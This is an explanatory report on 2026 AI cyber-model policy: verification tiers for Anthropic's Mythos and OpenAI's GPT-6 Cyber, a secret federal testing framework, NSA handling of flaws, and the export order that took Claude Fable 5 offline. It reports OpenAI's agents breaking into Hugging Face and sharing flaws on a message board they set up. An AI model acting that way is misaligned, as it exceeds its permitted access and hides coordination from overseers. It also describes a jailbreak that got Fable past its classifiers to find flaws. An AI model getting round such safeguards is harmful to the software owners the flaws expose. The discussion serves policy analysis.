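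OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, which it also rated Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model from the summer. OpenAI gave it first to a select group of Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest. As The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI's framework rates what a model can do but leaves open who gets to use it.

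In spring, OpenAI was admitting individuals and Anthropic was hand-picking organisations, but this has since partly reversed. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid Claude plan can now apply for Mythos 5.2 and expect a decision in about two days, while OpenAI doesn't let individuals apply for access to GPT-6 Cyber or for fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Biologists apply to Anthropic through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, because approval for security work does not lift the biology safeguards. OpenAI also reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive biology capabilities for vetted users, according to a summary of the model's system card by the security vendor NeuralTrust.

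### Is identity a better filter than content?

When attackers and defenders word a request identically, checking identity is a better filter than checking the text. Suppose 10,000 people send the same request for a model to write exploits, and 100 of them are attackers. A text filter can only accept or refuse all of them. An identity check that turns away 90% of the attackers and, by mistake, 10% of the defenders would admit 10 attackers and 8,910 defenders, reducing the attackers' share from 1% to about 0.1%.

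But the check also turns away 990 defenders, eleven for every attacker it stops. The figures are invented, but whenever attackers are rare, most of the people refused by even a fairly accurate check are honest. The ten attackers who get through may also do more damage than before, because the model now refuses fewer of their requests.

Verifying who opened an account does not rule out misuse. One of the people who got into Mythos in April worked for an Anthropic contractor and would probably have passed an identity check. A verified tester may not have permission to attack the server they name. OpenAI accepted in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether their work is authorised.

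Vetting the user also does not help if the model exceeds its instructions. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios reports that the agents had set up a message board where they left information about flaws they had found. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

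Both companies therefore still filter verified users' requests. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. This fits the analyst Avivah Litan's criticism of an earlier OpenAI identity check for organisations. Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check did not cover individual users, and that preventing misuse also requires attention to how people behave.

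OpenAI's test results show that even verified users' access still depends heavily on what they request. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a set of requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for the public and 2% for Blue users, who had passed an identity check. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model is still trained to refuse such requests. OpenAI recommends Blue for more routine work, which this test did not measure.

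### What the companies have disclosed

In April OpenAI said it was expanding access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, which is closer to a plan than a count of enrolled users. Anthropic gives no enrolment figure in its rules, but says high demand has slowed reviews for Red Team Access. Neither company reports in its rules what share of applicants it refuses, or how many of those refused were genuine defenders.

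There is more evidence about refusals after approval. Axios found in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers using GPT-5.5-Cyber had complained of persistent refusals. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work while the company works to reduce false alarms.

OpenAI has also admitted to a technical fault in its identity check. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again under the current requirements. OpenAI apologised and took responsibility for the error. It did not say how many people were affected or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed the check.

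The rules of both programmes contain no figures on misuse by verified users or on stolen accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that its checks will not prevent all misuse. The companies could publish yearly totals without revealing how they catch offenders, and low totals would be the best evidence that identity checks work.

### Defenders who cannot prove their standing

When a check turns away honest people, they will often be those with the fewest documents. For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts an established testing firm on one proof, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone or a firm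 founded six months ago cannot meet those requirements.

Both companies offer independent researchers a lower maximum level of access. Anthropic limits them to Defense Access. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though some might still have Red as an exception. OpenAI also excludes people under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

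The companies reply that most defenders don't need the higher tiers. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code and repair known flaws, and applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one can use it during the review. OpenAI has committed $1bn to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. This helps hospitals that can't afford the model, but not researchers who can't get verified because they lack a document.

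The cautious rule for exploit development is still reasonable, since an attacker could also set up a new company with one employee. But a researcher's record of responsibly reported flaws is harder to fake than a business registration. Anthropic already accepts such a record as proof from a testing firm and could accept it from individuals too.

### What users give up in privacy

Applicants for individual access submit identity documents, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Approved users give up some confidentiality. Anthropic keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and its verification programme normally requires that people be able to review what the automated monitors flag. A security tester's records may include a client's private code and details of unrepaired flaws, which attackers could exploit if they broke into the records.

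Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, but it was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, organisations already exempt from data retention can keep their exemption. OpenAI treats data retention separately from Daybreak approval, but warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models for customers whose requests it could not see. Monitoring is the main protection against a verified user who turns out to be an attacker, so some loss of privacy is hard to avoid. This affects individuals and small firms most, since they are less likely to have negotiated an exemption.

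### No appeal outside the company

OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. A user whose clearly defensive request is refused can ask support to look into it, but support does not refer the case to anyone outside the company. OpenAI may have a good reason to keep some checks secret, since an attacker could use an explanation to improve the next attempt, but that does not justify withholding from users that a photo was blurred or a document had expired.

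Anthropic has been more open about why it refuses organisations. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons including work outside cyber defence, an identity Anthropic could not confirm, a risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access, and mainly military, intelligence or police customers. By early December the page no longer included this list, but its instructions on what evidence to submit were more detailed.

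Applicants whom Anthropic turns down may reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It works with the US government to review every organisation for Specialized Access, but the organisations it invited into Project Glasswing move into that tier without a new approval for current models.

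## The 2026 executive order and its unpublished rules for testing models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed several federal agencies to write rules for testing the most capable AI models before release. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but it can only use powers that the president and the agencies already have. The agencies finished the rules by the deadline of 1 August, but the White House has refused to publish them.

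### What the order provides

The order's third section concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no figure or description that a developer could use to identify which models qualify. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests and set the threshold, and required them to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

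The director of the NSA makes the final "determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets it as judging a particular model. Either way, the NSA has a part in both, because it also helps develop the tests.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and permitted use, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

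The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a delay before public release. A company that handed over a model on 1 March and allowed the full period could give it to partners on 31 March. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

Other parts of the order are meant to widen access. CISA must help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

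### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, reported that under the draft the government would ask for models at least 90 days before public release.

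The shorter period matters to companies because rivals release new models every few weeks or months. It also gives testers less time. The Anthropic researchers who built Mythos needed about a month to learn what it could do. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut a minor win for the industry and thought the order was otherwise much like the drafts companies had complained about.

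### The tests that companies had already agreed to

The government was testing models before the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes voluntary agreements with developers. The department says CAISI also leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping with biological and chemical weapons.

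The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release under earlier agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May. CAISI also examines models that anyone can download. It ranked the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against others on nine public benchmarks. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not prevent attempts to develop exploits.

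Companies share unreleased models with CAISI voluntarily, and CAISI cannot block a release, whatever it finds. Its findings can still influence a company, particularly if customers and journalists can read them.

That became harder during 2026. Details of the May agreements disappeared from a government website, and officials did not immediately explain why, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Wall Street Journal then reported that several officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Gizmodo's summary adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally, and that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

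Members of both parties objected or asked questions. Republican Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) raised the reports with Cairncross in a letter of 26 June. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocked reports, the deleted documents and the reported removal of two CAISI leaders. Khanna's letter cites the Kimi K3 evaluation, so some of CAISI's work was still reaching people outside the government.

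### Rules that companies could read but not copy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August officials presented the finished version at the White House. Attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). They could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to work largely from memory (Axios, *Scoop*, 9 September 2026).

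Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one, meaning that the company keeps the weights, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those last two phrases. One participant summed up the definition for Axios as the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The order, by contrast, bases the term on hacking ability alone and does not exclude models whose weights are public.

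During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review it. They asked companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves companies less time to fix any problems found.

The rules would also limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets this as including the company's own staff. Such a limit would cover employees' use of a model before its announcement, as happened at Anthropic with Mythos, which rules on release usually miss. It might also slow the company's safety work, unless that work is exempt.

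Participants told Axios in September that basic questions were still unanswered, including how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. The final text had no procedure for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before release, although OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face.

### The dispute over publication

The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be either secret or published. When Axios asked about this in early August, a White House official replied that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them to everyone. Sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the framework was unpublished for national security reasons and because it was still changing.

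The second reason is weak, since agencies often publish drafts and revise them. The first reason could justify removing some passages. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details, while accepting that the government might need to withhold parts (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories, who disagree about most other things, include the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the free-market R Street Institute, the consumer group Public Citizen and the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

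The letter argues that rules known only to the largest companies disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and help the largest ones shape regulation in their favour. It also notes that Congress is trying to write a law on the same subject without seeing how the administration's system works. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) confirms that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks.

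Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to see government records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) lists people who had to make decisions without the rules, such as California legislators voting on AI standards, investors, and independent researchers who test models. It argues that publishing the rules after a model has gone through the process is too late for anyone to question how officials applied them in that case.

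The government reached an agreement with the group in September and handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed. On 30 October, Cairncross's office refused to release the central documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

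Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of records the government withheld. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record dealing with the framework's legal authority. Most of the others are emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model. The government said it could not separate out and release any part of the 30 records.

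It withheld the framework partly under an exemption for information classified to protect national security. This appears to conflict with the official's remark in August, which treated the framework as unclassified. The administration may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong. Either way, companies had already read it in a meeting, and disclosing a paragraph on whom a developer should contact seems unlikely to endanger the country. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

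### Should the threshold itself be secret?

The case for secrecy is stronger for the threshold than for the rest of the framework. A hostile government could learn from a published threshold which abilities American officials fear most, and so which ones to pursue. A developer might also adjust a model to score just below the threshold without making it safer. The tests themselves may contain real methods of attack, or flaws that nobody has fixed.

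The last two points are good reasons to hide the test questions but weaker reasons to hide the pass mark. A school can announce that 60% is a pass without handing out the exam, and American encryption rules worked similarly. Hostile governments can also learn what matters from other sources. The AI Security Institute has published the number of steps in its simulated network attack and how far each leading model got, and a foreign laboratory can build a similar exercise.

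A pass mark alone would not help developers much, however, because they would not know what 60% on an unknown exam meant. They would also need a description of the abilities tested, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help, and perhaps some retired test questions. The EU's AI Act, which Cooley contrasts with the American order, has public criteria for sorting AI systems by risk.

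Developers need this information to plan launches, because they have to book computing power, brief customers and set a date months ahead. They can ask the government whether a model is covered, but if they cannot predict the answer, they must either allow time for a possible delay in every launch or risk a late change.

Outsiders need to see the rules to catch mistakes. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes two kinds of mistake. Officials could designate a model that is not dangerous, which would take up the developer's time and cost the government money. Or they could miss a dangerous model, which the developer would then release without the extra precautions.

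Chance alone can produce such mistakes. Suppose that the rule covered any model that completed a simulated attack in at least three of ten attempts. Based on the AI Security Institute's results, it would cover Mythos Preview but miss GPT-5.5 by one success. But if two models each had a true success rate of 25%, the rule would cover one and not the other about half the time. The company whose model was covered would lose up to a month through bad luck.

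This rule is a hypothetical example, and the NSA may well run hundreds of attempts, but companies and the public cannot find out. As the Federation's memo points out, a developer also cannot check whether officials used the same standard for its rivals. This is awkward for a company in a dispute with the administration. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government has already retaliated against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Even officials who treat companies equally cannot show it while the rules are secret, though the secrecy itself does not prove favouritism.

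The best arrangement would be to keep the tasks classified but publish the kinds of ability they measure, the number of attempts and the procedure for repeating a close result. People with security clearances from outside the NSA could check the scoring, as the Federation's memo proposes.

### The NSA's other use for software flaws

The NSA spies abroad and defends the government's most sensitive networks. Both jobs give it expertise in judging a model's hacking ability that few civilian agencies could match. But the combination also creates the conflict of interest that Leicht raised.

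Testing a covered model means asking it to find security flaws. If it finds a new one in a widely used phone, the NSA could tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for an operation abroad. This conflict of interest could also affect earlier decisions about the threshold for covering a model and the number of trusted partners. A low threshold would give the government more models before anyone else had them, and a small group of partners would repair fewer flaws, leaving more for the NSA to use. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used its position in this way. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, but any such limits are in the unpublished framework.

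The NSA also has a consulting role in a second part of the order. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, announced in July, through which the government and companies coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches. The White House has not published the terms for companies taking part, so a company that reports a flaw cannot point to a public rule that stops an intelligence agency from exploiting the flaw before the patch is ready.

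The government does have a general procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the procedure's charter in 2017, and it works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
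2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, experts discuss the case and a board of agency representatives decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes intelligence agencies as well as the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to inform the software's maker within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders at least once a year.

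The board weighs a flaw's value for intelligence or police work against how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. Agencies concerned with defence have a vote, so the NSA does not decide alone. But the NSA runs the secretariat, the discussions are secret, and the charter makes exceptions for sensitive operations and for flaws covered by agreements with partners. An agreement with an AI company might fall under the second exception, depending on its terms.

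The NSA has both withheld and disclosed flaws in Microsoft Windows. It kept one flaw secret for years, until hackers obtained and released its tool for exploiting it. Criminals and hostile states used the tool in attacks around the world in 2017, including the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals. In 2020 the NSA found another serious flaw, reported it to Microsoft and took public credit.

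AI scans like Anthropic's also find thousands of flaws, too many for a board that discusses disputed flaws one by one to examine in the same detail. The longer a flaw waits for a decision, the more likely an attacker with a similar model will find it, so keeping it secret becomes less valuable as such models spread. A simple rule would require officials to report every flaw they find while testing a company's model to the software's maker, unless the board votes within days to keep it secret. The order contains no such rule and does not mention the board's review process.

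### How voluntary is it?

Nothing in Section 3 of the order may be used to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. A developer may decline to take part, or may release a model even after an unfavourable test.

Critics expect few companies to refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime", meaning a voluntary process that works like a required permit because refusing would hurt a company. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Federation's memo predicts instead that companies may stay away because the benefits are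 too small to justify the time and trouble. So far the larger companies have cooperated. Those at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan, and Google had said in July that it gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

A company that disagrees with a designation has little legal recourse. The order provides no appeal and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The company could still sue under another law, but it would be contesting a score on a test it had not seen.

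The order's promise of no mandatory licensing applies only to Section 3, and a later clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

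## The June 2026 export order that took two Claude models offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Project Glasswing partners. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer. The Commerce Department had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them, and the company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model that the public was already using.

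### From a phone call to a shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested $13bn in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire. In the week of the release, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify security flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested he tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy did so the same day and told Bessent that other companies' models were a worry too. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

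On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. This is a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a named item, and it takes effect at once, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had mostly used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's own staff. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

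Talks in Washington deadlocked the following Tuesday. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said this reduced friction. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected Mythos 5 partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again. Fable stayed offline until Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened it the next day.

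### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic said at first that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the flaws minor and already known, and said other public models could find them. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. An attacker would want this code most, but the first statement did not mention it.

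By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have continued with another model.

Officials took the jailbreak more seriously. Sacks, the former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). But Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger, and the government had not publicly explained it as of 24 June, as The Next Web noted in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

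The government may have had another reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. That would justify an emergency order much better than Amazon's report does. However, nobody has explained what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

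Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic's comparison with other models has limits. The company had a great deal of money at stake, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to request. A trick that gets a harmless request past a filter might also get a harmful one through.

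Fable's classifiers block dangerous and ambiguous requests, and also many that are probably harmless, a group Anthropic calls its safety margin. Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique got only requests in this margin past the classifiers. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a particular harmful ability, and a "universal" one would unlock a whole class of them. Before the launch, the company, outside firms and the American and British governments tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

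CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later examined both the original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department had pulled a model whose original safeguards its own experts later rated highly. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on this jailbreak, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

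### What warning did Anthropic get?

The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without describing it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official told Axios that the administration had been trying to persuade the company since early that day.

Sacks says that Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who denies that the company refused to resolve the problem. Politico's account suggests how both sides could believe their own version. Amodei asked for more time and information, which was close to refusing given the 90-minute deadline, and he did not promise to withdraw the models. Bessent called this response a "bad decision".

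Even by the officials' account, Anthropic had less than a day between their first request and the order, and had received only spoken evidence. It also had reason to think the release was acceptable. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, and Anthropic says officials explicitly approved the release. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order Trump had signed a week before the launch, but the agencies did not finish the testing framework under that order until August.

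Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, had written in June that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. Both statements could be true if CAISI assessed the model before it stopped work.

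### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on one section of a statute and one section of the regulations made under it.

Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether officials had first completed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, 2026). Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but the members had asked about section 4817, which has its own procedure.

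Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick cited this risk in his letter, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, via iTnews). In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis. But the order covered every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose, which the firm says was unprecedented.

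A Russian officer might just as well use an account opened in Ohio as one opened in Canada, so the risk officials could cite in reply isn't limited to foreign accounts. An export rule is also a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because American criminals can use jailbreaks too. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order and left Fable open to every American with the jailbreak unfixed.

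### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers also doubted that export law covered this kind of access. An export normally means that something leaves the country. The regulations add "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States and the law treats it as sent to that person's home country. But a person using Fable sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, without the model's weights being transferred.

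In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Kessler's bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown points out that Congress would hardly need such a bill if the department already had the power. Treating a whole AI model as a controlled item was also new. A Biden-era rule had covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had withdrawn it.

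The government might argue that access to a model amounts to release because users could distill it, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the argument weak because the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

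Another theory treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks this arguably includes some of what a model writes. This theory would be a sensible basis for restricting exploit code that a model writes for a foreign spy. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the two models themselves and did not single out any kind of answer.

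On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The critics have the better argument on remote access, because the department departed from its own published opinions. But courts often defer to the government on national security, so a challenge might still have failed.

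### A customer sues

On 23 June an Anthropic customer brought such a challenge. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, builds drafting and case-management software on Anthropic's models and sells it to lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225), it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would also seek a temporary block. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because rivals would move ahead while it waited.

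Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Anthropic did not join the case, and had good reason not to, since it was negotiating with the same department to get its models back online.

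Legion had dropped the suit by the end of July because access had returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge decided whether using a model remotely is an export. An order that lasts 18 days can seriously damage a small company and still end before a court rules on it.

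### What changed before the models returned

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. The company says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no company knows how to build such safeguards, and Anthropic had said the same when it launched Fable. The government eventually accepted a set of promises and a fix for one known bypass technique.

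In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models and safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much more an attacker could do with a jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily other people could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when officials and Anthropic had the same report but no agreed way to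 rate the severity of the jailbreak it described.

The Commerce Department can bring the controls back if circumstances change or it decides Anthropic has broken its promises. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other companies are affected too. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's process, which is supposed to be voluntary.

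### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many people doubted the government's motives because it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never put on an American business, and barred contractors from using Claude in defence work. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Fortune reported at the time that most legal experts thought the law did not allow that requirement.

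Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that the government was punishing it for speech that the First Amendment protects. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures. In August she ruled them illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A narrower case about a different rule was still pending in a Washington appeals court.

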